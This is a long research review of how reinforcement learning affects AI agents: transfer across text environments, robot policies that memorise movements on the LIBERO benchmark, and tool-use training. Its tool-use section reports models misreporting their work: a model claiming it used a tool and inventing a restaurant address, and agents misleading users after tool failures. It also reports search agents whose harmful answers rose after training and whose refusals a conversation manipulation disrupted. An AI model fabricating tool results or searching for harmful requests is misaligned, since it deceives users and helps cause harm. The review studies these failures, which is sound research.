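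They did not test this explanation by removing the list, and it does not explain why the 3B model's WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4 after the same training. But the 7B model's decline was probably not due to chance in one run. When Xi and colleagues trained it on TextCraft and then on BabyAI, the second stage cut its WebShop score from 38.3 to 23.0. With ALFWorld as the first stage, the score fell from 34.3 to 25.7.

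### What training can cost elsewhere

Liu and colleagues, most of them at Meta, found that scores in held-out environments usually fell as training scores rose. They used Llama 3.1 8B in WebShop, ALFWorld, Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) and SciWorld (a simulated laboratory). The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so its scores there had almost no room to fall. They therefore prepared two starting models, one with 20 steps of reinforcement learning in WebShop and the other with supervised tuning on expert demonstrations from SciWorld and a model's own attempts in WebShop and ALFWorld. They then trained each starting model in a single environment for 150 steps and repeated every run with three random seeds.

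When training started from the supervised model, success in the training environment rose by 20 to 61 points, but all 12 held-out scores fell, by a little over 4 points on average. When training started from the other model, four of the six held-out scores fell, some steeply. Training in ALFWorld cut success on WebShop from 34.4% to 15.2%.

Xi and colleagues trained and tested on the same pair of environments and saw the opposite result, with the 7B model's WebShop score rising from 28.6 to 34.3. The starting points may explain much of the disagreement, because Liu and colleagues' model had just learned WebShop and could forget it, while Xi and colleagues' model had not been trained on it. The models and prompts also differed. Neither result settles whether training in one environment usually helps or harms performance in others, but in both experiments large gains in the training environment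 came with much smaller and less predictable changes elsewhere.

#### Which environments preserve other skills

Liu and colleagues linked better held-out results to two properties of the training environment: how much information the agent has to read at each step, measured as the average number of characters in an observation, and planning complexity, measured as the average number of steps per attempt, with each failed attempt counted as 50. SciWorld and Sokoban have observations of roughly 2,900 and 3,100 characters and take about 44 steps. Agents trained in these environments kept more of their other skills than agents trained in ALFWorld, where observations are about 1,600 characters, or in WebShop, which takes only 34 steps. Realism did not explain the ranking, since training on Sokoban's abstract grid gave better results than training in ALFWorld's simulated household.

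Many pairs of properties would fit a ranking of only four environments, and Liu and colleagues call this evidence indicative. SciWorld produced the smallest gain in training and ALFWorld the largest, so a simpler explanation is that agents forget less when they learn less. To test this, Liu and colleagues doubled the length of the Sokoban training. The supervised model's gain there grew to 68 points, more than the 61 from ALFWorld, yet it still scored 36.9% on WebShop, against 30.5% for the agent trained in ALFWorld. On SciWorld the two scored about the same. How much an agent learns is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

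They also changed one property directly by adding irrelevant text, such as a remark about the colour of a wall, to the observations in about half of the training attempts. The goals, actions and rewards stayed the same. This resembles an older practice in robotics of varying a simulator's textures, lighting and physics so that a robot can cope with the real world. Of 15 held-out scores, 11 improved, 3 fell and 1 stayed the same. For example, after training in ALFWorld, the first starting model scored 23.8% on WebShop with the added text and 15.2% without it, both well below its original 34.4%. The test shows that distracting text can help an agent keep its skills. It is weaker evidence about environments such as SciWorld, where much of the extra text may be useful.

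#### Two choices that a training score can hide

Mid-training is extra training on chosen domains between pretraining and reinforcement learning, and Liu and colleagues treat their supervised tuning as a form of it. This tuning helped the model retain its skill in the domains it covered. After reinforcement learning in Sokoban, the supervised model's success rate on WebShop fell from 38.3% to 34.0%, while the other starting model's fell from 34.4% to 15.0%. But the tuning did not cover Sokoban, where the supervised model lost more skill than the other model. After training on WebShop, its success rate on Sokoban fell from 14.1% to 9.0%, while the other model's stayed at about 12.5%.

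Step-by-step reasoning had an even larger effect in some runs. With the first starting model, agents trained in ALFWorld scored 77.0% there without written reasoning and 73.0% with it. On WebShop, they scored 0.8% without reasoning and 15.2% with it. A developer who looked only at the ALFWorld score would have chosen the version that did much worse on WebShop. However, some agents did better on Sokoban without reasoning.

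### Larger models and more environments

These experiments used models of at most 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones, and trained them mostly in one environment at a time. Defenders of reinforcement learning can reply that larger models transfer more, that developers now train in many environments, and that the usual alternative, supervised tuning, does more damage.

There is some support for the point about size. *EnvScaler* (2026) found that the benefit of reinforcement learning varied more between models than the benefit of supervised tuning, and it attributes this partly to small models learning poor strategies that fail in unseen environments. The best counter-example to the small-model results comes from Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*. They trained GLM 4.6, a model with 357 billion parameters, on 1,000 tasks in a simulated customer-support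 department for a seller of computer parts. Its pass rate on 150 new tasks there rose from 25.4% to 36.8%. It also improved on all four outside tests they report:

| Outside test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Simple function calls | 91.5% | 93.5% |
| Parallel function calls | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| τ²-Bench Retail, customer service in a shop | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Toolathlon, long tasks across 32 applications | 18.8% | 25.6% |

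GLM 4.6 gained an average of 5.2 points outside the training environment, nearly half of its gain in training. For Xi and colleagues' 7B model, the share was about a twelfth, but the ratios differ mainly because GLM 4.6 gained less in training. Its outside gain was not much larger than the 7B model's 3.4 points. The shop test also closely resembles the training job, so Toolathlon, whose tasks include managing servers and grading coursework, is better evidence of broad transfer. Mehta and colleagues, who work for Surge AI, which built the training environment, credit the environment's realism for the transfer but did not compare it with a simpler version.

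Even large models seem to generalise poorly from a single training environment. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's report on a 120-billion-parameter model, states that reinforcement learning in a single environment led to "severe regressions on other benchmarks", but gives no figures. Training on 21 environments at once, including mathematics, coding, safety and tool use, produced stable gains.

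Other evidence also favours varied training environments. When *Agent-World* (2026) increased the number of environments from 0 to 1,978, the average score on four outside test domains rose from 18.4% to 38.5%, with smaller gains after 500 environments. *EnvFactory* (2026) also found diminishing returns from 50 to 85 environments. In *Agent-World*, however, one web-search test accounts for half of the average gain, and the models had supervised tuning before reinforcement learning, so the effects of the two stages are hard to separate. The 8B model's score on one category of simple function calls also fell from 90.2% to 83.3%.

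More environments usually mean more data, which could by itself explain such gains. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) helps to rule out this explanation in one case. It compares Llama 3.1 8B trained on 25,000 real programming problems with the same model trained on 20,000 synthetic ones spread over four kinds of task. The smaller but more varied set led to better results on mathematics tests outside the training environment.

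Training in several environments can also recover lost performance by including the test environments in training. When Xi and colleagues trained the 7B model on WebShop and then on TextCraft, it scored 86.3 on WebShop and 82.5 on TextCraft, about as well as models trained on either one alone. Training on all five environments in sequence worked about as well as mixing them. This helps a developer who knows where an agent will work, but it does not show transfer to a held-out environment. Results on environments outside the training sequence still depended on the training order. The model scored 40.6 on TextCraft after training on BabyAI and then SearchQA, but 25.0 after the reverse order.

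The comparison with supervised tuning favours reinforcement learning more clearly. *PivotRL* (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model separately in four agent domains, using the same expert trajectories for both methods. Its form of reinforcement learning trains the model on single decisions taken from those trajectories instead of whole attempts. Across eight tests outside the training domains, scores rose by an average of 0.21 points after reinforcement learning and fell by 9.83 after supervised tuning. In the worst case, supervised tuning on terminal commands cut the model's score on a mathematics competition from 86.0% to 21.6%, while reinforcement learning left it at 82.9%.

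Those outside tests cover subjects such as mathematics, coding and translation rather than other agent environments, so an average change near zero means that the model kept what it knew but does not show that its new skill transferred. The result is also hard to reconcile with the severe regressions in *Nemotron 3 Super*, another NVIDIA project, which used PivotRL for its agent training. The two projects differ in model and training mixture, and without figures for the regressions there is no way to tell which difference matters.

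The newer evidence therefore weakens one part of the case against narrow metrics. Training an agent in one environment does not always make it perform worse in others, and training it in many environments often helps. But researchers found both the gains and the losses by testing agents outside the training environment, so a score from inside it is still not a reliable substitute for those tests.

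Broad training also makes it harder to tell which tests fall outside the training environments. Nemotron 3 Super's supervised tuning included 279,116 simulated customer-service conversations from 838 domains. A customer-service benchmark may be a held-out environment for a model trained only on WebShop, but it resembles Nemotron's training data. Readers can tell the difference only if developers list their training environments.

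## Perception: robot policies that pass the standard test and fail when the scene changes

The text environments in those experiments differed in their rules and commands. A robot that works from camera images can fail after much smaller changes, such as a moved bottle or a tilted camera.

### How the standard robot test works

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a foundation model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. A typical example is OpenVLA, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. Its image encoder converts a camera image into tokens, and a language model processes these with the instruction and outputs tokens that represent movements instead of words. Each number in a movement command falls into one of 256 bins, which replace the 256 least-used tokens in the language model's vocabulary, as Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) explain in *What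 Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* Other models, such as π0 and π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence, have a separate network that generates a short sequence of continuous movements.

Most VLAs learn by imitation. People steer a robot through a task, and the model learns to predict the recorded movements from the images and the instruction. Developers apply reinforcement learning afterwards, if at all. Most of the failures below therefore occur in policies trained by imitation, and whether reinforcement learning fixes them is a separate question.

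LIBERO is the usual simulated test. Most papers use four of its suites, each with ten tasks. The Spatial suite varies where objects stand, the Object suite varies which item the robot must fetch, the Goal suite varies what it must do with the same items, and the Long suite requires several steps. Each task comes with 50 human demonstrations and 50 fixed starting states. A standard evaluation runs every task 50 times, or 2,000 attempts in all. An attempt passes if

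G(s_t, l) = 1 for some step t ≤ H

Here s_t is the state of the simulator at step t, l is the instruction, H is the time limit, and G checks a condition such as whether the salad dressing is in the basket. The result of G does not depend on how the robot found the dressing.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks have the same instructions, objects, backgrounds and success conditions as the training tasks. Only the starting positions differ, and by too little to notice by eye. A policy could therefore pass by recognising the scene and repeating the movement it learned there, without locating the target object.

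### Moving the objects

Zhou and colleagues looked for signs of such memorised movements. When they replaced the salad dressing with a can of alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the dressing entirely, the gripper closed on air where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", the robot fetched the dressing anyway. These are illustrative examples, reported without success counts.

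Their benchmark, LIBERO-PRO, measures the problem by changing one aspect of a task at a time. Singh and Kanjilal (2026), in *RageVLA*, reprint its public leaderboard and add a model of their own. Averaged over the four suites, the success rates are:

| What changes | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 | RageVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects' appearance | 93% | 91% | 96% | 72% |
| Wording of the instruction | 97% | 91% | 96% | 93% |
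| Surroundings | 68% | 39% | 53% | 86% |
| Objects' positions | 0% | 0% | 21% | 59% |
| The task itself | 0% | 0% | 1% | 52% |
| Total | 52% | 44% | 53% | 72% |

OpenVLA never succeeded after objects swapped places or the task changed, yet its average success rate is 52%. A memorised movement still works when only the wording or an object's colour is different, so these easier tests raise the average.

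The zeros for changed tasks are weaker evidence than they look. LIBERO-PRO's software takes the instruction from the name of the task file, which stays the same when the task changes. Singh and Kanjilal warn that a typical evaluation program would then give the robot the old instruction but check for the new goal, so a robot that followed the instruction would fail. They cite a rerun, posted in an online discussion, in which π0.5 scored 4% on changed tasks with the old instruction and 26% with the correct one. The same fault would leave the "reworded" instructions unchanged, which may be why those scores are so high. It doesn't affect the position test, where the original instruction is still correct.

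Singh and Kanjilal also measured how far an object can move before π0.5 fails. The model passed all 200 attempts on the Object suite when every object was in its usual place. With the target shifted along one axis of the table, it passed 91% at 7 cm, 60% at 14 cm, 40% at 21 cm and 11% at 28 cm. A robot replaying one fixed path would probably miss a box moved 14 cm, so π0.5 adjusts to what its cameras show, but only over short distances.

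RageVLA still had an 87% success rate at 28 cm. It has 0.21 billion parameters, compared with 3.3 billion for π0.5, but it trained on about 133,000 simulated demonstrations with randomly placed objects and furniture. To check that it acts on the positions it perceives, Singh and Kanjilal gave each detected object another object's position and left the camera images unchanged. Success in the original layouts fell from 96.5% to 21.5%.

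### Ignored instructions and ignored images

Fei, Wang and colleagues published *LIBERO-Plus* in October 2025, the same month as LIBERO-PRO. It tests ten models, nine of them trained by imitation, under seven kinds of change: camera viewpoint, the robot arm's starting pose, instruction wording, lighting, background textures, image noise and object layout. π0's success rate fell from 94.2% on the original tasks to 15.8% when the main camera moved and 6.6% when the arm started in a different pose. OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, fell from 97.1% to 59.7% and 37.2% under the same two changes, but kept 92.4% with new background textures. A variant without a wrist camera fell from 95.3% to 16.8% when the main camera moved. The wrist camera travels with the arm, so its view stays useful when the main camera moves.

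Rewording the instruction lowered the models' success less, by about 25 points on average and by under 16 for OpenVLA-OFT. This could be because the models understand language well or because they mostly ignore it. To find out, Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction. Its success barely changed on the Object suite but fell considerably on the Long suite. They then changed both the instruction and the goal, for example from fetching alphabet soup to fetching tomato sauce that was also in the scene. Success dropped almost to zero, and the robot tended to carry out the original task.

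If each training scene always comes with the same instruction, a model can identify the task from the image alone and ignore the instruction without doing worse in training. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) produced this effect deliberately in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*. They trained a model on two groups of tasks, showing one group only from the left and the other only from the right, then swapped the viewpoints. After the swap, the model never completed the task in its instruction. It scored 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1 for doing the task associated with the viewpoint instead.

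The problem also occurs outside simulators. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) taught a physical robot running π0.5 to rotate a carrot and to move a banana back by 5 cm. The robot did both tasks almost perfectly but could not reliably rotate the banana or move the carrot back.

Fei and colleagues similarly tested whether the models rely on images. When they blacked out every camera, success fell to nearly zero, so the models do need camera input. When they blacked out only the main camera, three models still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of attempts.

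Models that answer questions about pictures can often do so without seeing the pictures. In *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) removed the images from MMMU, a set of university-level questions about charts, diagrams and photographs. Google's Gemini Pro still answered 42.9% correctly, well above the rate for guessing. SPHINX-X-MoE scored 43.6% without images, far more than the language model it was built on, probably because some test questions had leaked into its multimodal training data. A developer who saw only the ordinary MMMU score could not tell how much of it came from reading the images.

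### Higher totals, uneven profiles

Robot policies have improved a great deal on LIBERO-Plus since 2025. The table compares two of the original models with two from autumn 2026, SimpleMemVLA (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) and a version of ABot-M0 that Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained for *RoboSeed*. For all four, the only robot demonstrations in final training came from the standard LIBERO tasks, a setting researchers call zero-shot.

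| What changes | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | SimpleMemVLA | ABot-M0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 13.8% | 56.4% | 76.9% | 65.7% |
| Arm's starting pose | 6.0% | 31.9% | 68.4% | 60.8% |
| Wording | 58.8% | 79.5% | 68.6% | 83.9% |
| Lighting | 85.0% | 88.7% | 96.4% | 94.9% |
| Background | 81.4% | 93.3% | 96.8% | 94.1% |
| Image noise | 79.0% | 75.8% | 74.2% | 90.2% |
| Object layout | 68.9% | 74.2% | 78.0% | 79.1% |
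| Total | 53.6% | 69.6% | 78.4% | 80.0% |

These figures come from the final benchmark of 10,030 task variants, so the older models' scores differ slightly from those in Fei and colleagues' first experiment. Other recent totals are higher still. *ZimaBlue* (2026) reports 86.7% zero-shot, though camera changes remain a major weakness.

Models with similar totals can have opposite weaknesses. *Leap-VLA* (2026) reports a total of 69.2%, almost the same as OpenVLA-OFT's. But Leap-VLA succeeded in 68.4% of cases with a new starting pose, more than twice OpenVLA-OFT's rate, and in only 55.6% with a new background, where OpenVLA-OFT managed 93.3%. Yin and colleagues also list MemoryVLA++, whose total of 73.1% is a few points above OpenVLA-OFT's. It succeeded in 68.9% of cases with a new starting pose but in only 36.4% under camera changes, compared with 56.4% for OpenVLA-OFT. OpenVLA-OFT would therefore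 be the better of these two for a robot whose camera sometimes gets knocked, but not for an arm that starts from a different position each time.

Some totals are inconsistent with the scores they combine. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports a pooled rate of 87.8% over all variants, but 60.9% under camera changes and 58.4% under layout changes. Weighted by the benchmark's official number of variants of each kind, its published scores give a total of at most about 83%, even assuming a perfect score for image noise. Ranking its total against the others therefore requires knowing which variants it covers.

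The benchmark also changes only one thing at a time, whereas in a real kitchen the light, the camera angle and the position of a bowl may all change at once. Fei and colleagues applied pairs of changes to OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 trials per pair, and found that the combinations reduced performance more than expected from the separate effects.

### Training for the harder test

Once a robustness test has a leaderboard, developers can train for it. Along with the LIBERO-Plus test, Fei and colleagues generated over 20,000 successful demonstrations with altered scenes. Training a version of OpenVLA-OFT on them raised its LIBERO-Plus total from 67.9% to 79.5%. Success under camera changes rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but success with a new starting pose rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The training taught the model to handle some of the changes on the test, but there is little sign that it made the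 model robust in general.

Results are easier to compare when researchers report the two settings separately. *Libra-VLA* (2026) reports 79.5% zero-shot and 82.3% after training on the LIBERO-Plus set. ZimaBlue's zero-shot total is higher than both, so recent progress can't all come from training on the changes used in the test. Broader pretraining probably accounts for part of it. In *TBD-VLA* (2026), large-scale pretraining added 58 percentage points under camera changes.

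The settings are not always clearly separate. RageVLA's training data contained no layouts from LIBERO-PRO, but it included random positions, new surroundings and reworded instructions, which are three of the five things that LIBERO-PRO changes. Singh and Kanjilal did not vary the objects' colours or textures, and when those changed on the Long suite, RageVLA's success rate fell to 45%, while π0.5's was 92%.

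*LIBERO-MOR* (2026) applies each change at three strengths. As the camera shift increased, the success rate of the robot model GR00T-N1.7 fell from 63% to 46% and then 29%. Paraphrased instructions left it at about 61%, but typing errors cut it to 42.5% at the highest strength. *ELMO* (2026) notes a software fault in LIBERO-Plus, which can add camera settings from a file's name to the end of the instruction. Unless researchers remove these settings, a test of vision also changes the text.

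### What reinforcement learning changes

RIPT-VLA was the only model in Fei and colleagues' study trained with reinforcement learning. It starts from OpenVLA-OFT and continues training with a pass-or-fail reward. It scored 97.5% on the standard LIBERO test, compared with 97.1% for OpenVLA-OFT. On LIBERO-Plus it scored 68.4%, compared with 69.6%, and it did no better on any of the seven kinds of change. The gap in total LIBERO-Plus scores is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that the extra training made the model more robust.

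Reinforcement learning could not easily help here, because the algorithm learns from differences in reward between attempts and OpenVLA-OFT already succeeded on nearly all of them. The reward also came from LIBERO's fixed scenes, where a memorised movement receives the same reward as one guided by the cameras.

Reinforcement learning gave a better result in a controlled comparison by Liu and colleagues, in the study that describes OpenVLA's action tokens. They trained OpenVLA by imitation and by reinforcement learning to pick up an object and place it in a container, using scenes that varied across 16 tables, 16 objects and many positions. They then tested both versions in conditions absent from training. Reinforcement learning did much better than imitation when the arm or the objects started in new positions or an object moved during the attempt. It did somewhat better with unfamiliar objects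 and instructions, and about the same with new tables, textures and image noise. The varied training scenes may explain why reinforcement learning helped here and not in RIPT-VLA, since a fixed movement would have failed and earned no reward. Neither study tested that explanation directly.

Reinforcement learning can also improve a planner that directs a robot policy. *AgenticRoboRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter language model to give commands to a VLA that was left unchanged. On LIBERO-Plus, the planner's success rate rose from 19.2% before training to 66.7% after imitation learning and 72.2% after further reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning improved the score for all seven kinds of change, but it also gave the planner more experience, so the gain may not be due to the method alone.

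The average does not show how many individual results changed in each direction. After reinforcement learning, the planner solved 1,547 cases it had previously failed and failed 999 it had previously solved. Each case ran only once, so some of these changes are due to chance. The same team's 71.0% on LIBERO-PRO is a different kind of result, because the planner had trained on those altered tasks from other starting states.

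The case for reinforcement learning is weakest on visual changes. *What to Ignore, What to React* (2026) observes that tuned policies can still generalise poorly when the scene looks different. It adds a training signal that keeps the robot's actions steady under irrelevant changes and makes them respond to relevant ones.

### Whether a fixed scene is a fair test

Defenders of LIBERO can argue that it tests control, and that keeping the scene fixed isolates control from perception. Grasping a bowl and setting it on a stove takes precision even when the bowl always starts in the same place. The scores also separated weak policies from strong ones for years. In Yin and colleagues' comparison, OpenVLA completed 53.7% of attempts on the Long suite and SimpleMemVLA completed 95.0%. Some researchers also make no broader claim from their scores. *APT* (2026) reports a LIBERO average of 96.1% only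 to confirm that its training method did not damage the policy's ability to do familiar tasks.

Some of the harder tests are also more severe than their descriptions suggest. Fei and colleagues call their changes modest, but they include moving the camera to twice its original distance. A factory robot with a bolted camera and parts in fixed trays does not need to handle that. At LIBERO-PRO's largest displacement, 35 cm, half of the attempts were impossible for any policy because the object was out of reach, the basket was off the table or the file would not load.

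The defence of the score holds for a robot that will work in the scene where it trained. It is weaker if the score is meant to measure control in general, because a policy can earn full marks in a fixed scene by replaying a movement or by guiding one by sight, and these are different skills. LIBERO scores also barely separate the best policies now. At a 97% success rate, the standard error over 2,000 attempts is about 0.4 percentage points, as large as the gap between OpenVLA-OFT and RIPT-VLA.

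Changing the scene can reverse the ranking of two policies. Kim and colleagues compared their own policy, DILL, with the version of OpenVLA-OFT that has no wrist camera. On standard LIBERO, OpenVLA-OFT led by 95.3% to 81.6%. Averaged over changes in camera, lighting, background and image noise, DILL led by 69.1% to 57.7%. DILL's advantage comes partly from its pretraining, which included altered viewpoints and degraded images. Still, a buyer with a movable camera would have chosen the wrong policy by relying on the standard score.

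## Tool use: rising rewards and worsening judgement about when to use a tool

When an agent calls a tool, a correct answer earns the same reward whether or not the agent needed the tool. A robot in a fixed scene presents a similar problem, because it can earn the same reward whether it looks at the object or replays a movement.

### How a tool call earns reward

When the booking assistant looks something up, the tool call is an action, and the result the harness returns is an observation. Training changes the probability of the text the model wrote, including the call, and usually leaves out the text the tool returned.

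The reward usually depends only on the final answer. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) observes that recent training methods reward correct answers and limit excessive tool use only by capping calls per attempt. Because GRPO reinforces every step of a passing attempt, it also makes any useless call in that attempt more likely.

Suppose the agent searches the web for opening hours that are already on the screen, then reports them correctly. Training reinforces the search. If the agent says that a tool confirmed the hours when no tool ran, and the hours happen to be right, training reinforces the false statement. Training can also encourage harmful calls indirectly. The training questions are usually harmless and have known answers, so training rewards turning each question straight into a search query and rarely rewards declining to search. The agent may then turn a dangerous request straight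 into a search query too.

Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, give a condition for when a call is worth making:

P(correct | call) − P(correct | no call) > (λ / R) × extra cost of the call

Here R is the reward for a correct answer and λ is the weight that training puts on cost. If only the answer counts, λ is 0, so any improvement in the chance of success justifies a call. A call that makes no difference to the answer doesn't lower the reward.

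Take 100 questions to the booking assistant. It can answer 60 from the screen, and the other 40 require a look-up in the clinic's database. The figures are invented:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, of the 60 on the screen | 57 | 56 |
| Correct, of the 40 needing a look-up | 18 | 34 |
| Overall accuracy | 75% | 90% |
| Necessary calls | 20 | 38 |
| Unnecessary calls | 30 | 60 |

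On the 40 harder questions, attempts with a look-up usually pass and those without one fail, so training strongly favours looking things up. On the other 60, look-ups carry no penalty, so nothing stops the habit from spreading to them. Accuracy rises by 15 points while unnecessary calls double. If the developer subtracted 0.05 per call from a reward of 1 for a correct answer, a call would increase the expected reward only when it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than 5 percentage points, which the necessary look-ups would easily do and the others would not.

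Zeng and colleagues saw much the same pattern when they trained Qwen2.5 models to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter. When they rewarded only correct answers, the 7-billion-parameter model went from 2.2 rounds of tool calls per competition problem to 6.8. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, its accuracy rose from 60.7% to 92.3% and its calls rose from 1.5 to 2.2 per problem. They then continued training but subtracted 0.05 per call from the reward for correct answers. The resulting model scored 92.4% on GSM8K with only 0.3 calls per problem, so most of the earlier calls on GSM8K had been unnecessary.

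However, more tool calls do not always mean worse judgement. On a number puzzle in *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), reinforcement learning raised a model's working tool calls from below one per attempt to about one, and accuracy also improved. A count of calls is useful only alongside a measure of whether the task required them.

### Calling tools that do not exist

An agent also has to recognise when it has no suitable tool. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested this with requests that each required a particular tool from a set of 296. In the first condition, the agent had no tools. In the second, it had one irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The correct response in both was to say that the necessary tool was missing. A language model judged the responses and counted a failure if the agent invented a tool, used the irrelevant one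 or made up an answer.

One request was to find a restaurant's address using a named tool. Before further training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct replied that it had used the tool and gave the address as 123 Delicious St, Foodville.

Yin and colleagues then trained this model with GRPO on SynTool, a set of synthetic tasks that each come with the tools needed to solve them. A model can do well on such tasks without ever learning to say that a tool is missing. They saved a copy every 100 training steps and tested each one. As the reward on SynTool's validation tasks rose, so did the failure rate in both conditions:

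| Version of the model | Task reward | Failures with no tool | Failures with an irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.22 | 34.8% | 54.7% |
| Trained to call tools directly | 0.28 | 41.4% | 63.6% |
| Trained to reason, then call tools | 0.45 | 90.2% | 100.0% |
| Last version, plus a warning in the prompt | 0.44 | 87.5% | 98.9% |
| Last version, plus preference training | 0.34 | 55.8% | 71.4% |

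Training on mathematics problems with no tools also raised both failure rates, so the increase was not merely due to overfitting to tool tasks. The model remained nearly as good at following instructions, with its scores on two tests falling by only 2.6 and 1.4 points. On a separate test of tool calling over several turns, it improved from 13.6% to 23.5%. A developer who relied on that test would have concluded that the agent had become better at using tools, but this was true only when it had the right ones.

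Yin and colleagues attribute most of the rise in failures to written reasoning, because failures rose much less in the version trained without it. But that version also learned much less of the task, with a reward of 0.28 against 0.45, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of successful training.

Neither remedy worked well. Adding a line to the prompt that forbade the agent to use tools it did not have made almost no difference. Preference training with DPO cut failures substantially, using pairs that favoured honest admissions over invented calls and proper calls over needless refusals. But it also erased about half of the reward the agent had gained in training, and the agent still failed more often than the original model.

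A prompt worked far better against a related failure, in which the model misleads the user after a tool returns nothing usable. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev et al., 2026) tested this with Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the tool reported an error, the model never misled the user under the standard prompt. When the tool reported success but left the requested value blank, the model misled the user in 45.3% of cases, usually by presenting unusable data as an answer. A prompt requiring the model to state, before answering, whether the retrieval had worked cut misleading responses across all kinds of failure from 14.1% to 0.87%. Scoring only whether the answer is correct would miss this improvement, because an honest report of a failed tool and an invented value both count as wrong.

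The harness can also cause invented results. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined the incorrect runs of 13 models and found fabricated tool use in 0% to 42.5% of those runs, depending on the model. In many cases, a model wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same response, and the harness accepted the answer without running the tool. Qwen2.5-14B issued calls in 61% of its runs in this harness but in 93.5% when it used its built-in calling format.

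### Calling a tool because of a cue

An agent can also call a real tool for the wrong reason. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 factual questions, which benefit from web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which benefit from Python. In each training run, they added a superficial cue to every factual question, such as a label resembling an entry in a web index. The cue contained no information about whether the agent needed to search.

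They then gave the agent mathematics problems with and without the cue and measured the difference in how often it searched:

Δ = search rate with the cue − search rate without it

With the web-index label, the search rate rose from 0.9% to 40.1% on GSM8K and from 2.7% to 22.6% on harder mathematics problems. Accuracy on GSM8K was 84.4% without the label and 83.0% with it, so checking answers alone would barely have revealed the change. Another cue, an instruction about how to format the answer, raised the search rate by 9.5 points, while accuracy fell from 93.4% to 81.6%.

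Adding cues that suggested programming to the mathematics problems in training led to little or no extra use of Python on factual questions. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference between these cues and the search cues to how well the agent had learned each task. During training, its accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but stayed between about 45% and 50% on mathematics. The agent had learned when searching helped, so it could associate the search cue with a successful behaviour.

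The evidence for this explanation comes from only two tools, which differ in more than how well the agent had mastered them. Yang and colleagues ruled out one alternative by swapping the cues. Programming cues on factual questions raised searching by at most 3.5 points, so the cue's meaning matters as well as the agent's skill. The effect also depended on how consistently the cue appeared with the search task. The formatting cue still had a strong effect when 80% of the examples containing it were search questions, but the effect vanished at 70%. Each experiment was a single run of 30 training steps, so that threshold may not hold elsewhere.

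To remove the habit, Yang and colleagues had GPT-5 Nano judge whether each call was necessary and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each unnecessary one. The agent then searched on at most 0.3% of the mathematics problems, with or without a cue, and its accuracy held up. But searching is never necessary on those problems, so an agent that never searched would also pass this test. Yang and colleagues do not report whether the agent still searched when a factual question required it. Their judge also counts double-checking as unnecessary, which would be a poor rule for an assistant about to make a payment.

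### Search agents that become more useful and less safe

A needless search wastes time, but some searches help a user do harm. Two studies from October 2025 trained search agents to answer questions and then gave them harmful requests.

Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSearch*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on about 79,000 question-and-answer pairs, rewarding correct answers. They then measured how often the agents gave harmful answers on three sets of dangerous requests. WildTeaming, the hardest set, consists of requests designed to get around a model's refusals. The results for the 7-billion-parameter model, trained with an algorithm called PPO, were:

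| | Model without search | Search agent before training | After training for usefulness | After SafeSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, Redteaming Resistance Benchmark | 16.2% | 29.1% | 32.4% | 2.2% |
| Harmful answers, StrongREJECT | 14.3% | 27.3% | 36.3% | 0.2% |
| Harmful answers, WildTeaming | 81.7% | 83.9% | 87.3% | 1.9% |
| Correct answers, TriviaQA | 39.2% | 45.5% | 54.9% | 54.9% |
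| Correct answers, HotpotQA | 19.7% | 28.1% | 38.3% | 39.8% |

On the first two sets, access to search raised harmful answers by 13 points each, more than the 3 and 9 points added by training for usefulness. Training also made the agent search more often in response to harmful requests, and a larger share of its searches were unsafe. The result also depends on the algorithm. When Zhan and colleagues used GRPO instead of PPO, training for usefulness left the agent less harmful than the untrained one on all three sets, at 23.0%, 20.0% and 78.8%.

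*Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (Yang, Padarha and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford-led study, found a safety weakness that ordinary use did not reveal. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 3 billion, then scored refusals, answers and search queries from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning safer behaviour. On ordinary harmful requests, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 91.8 for refusal before training and 92.5 after. A simple manipulation of the conversation disrupted these refusals. The safety score for the trained model's search queries fell from 72.3 to 22.7 in the worst case, and the model often followed one harmful search with others.

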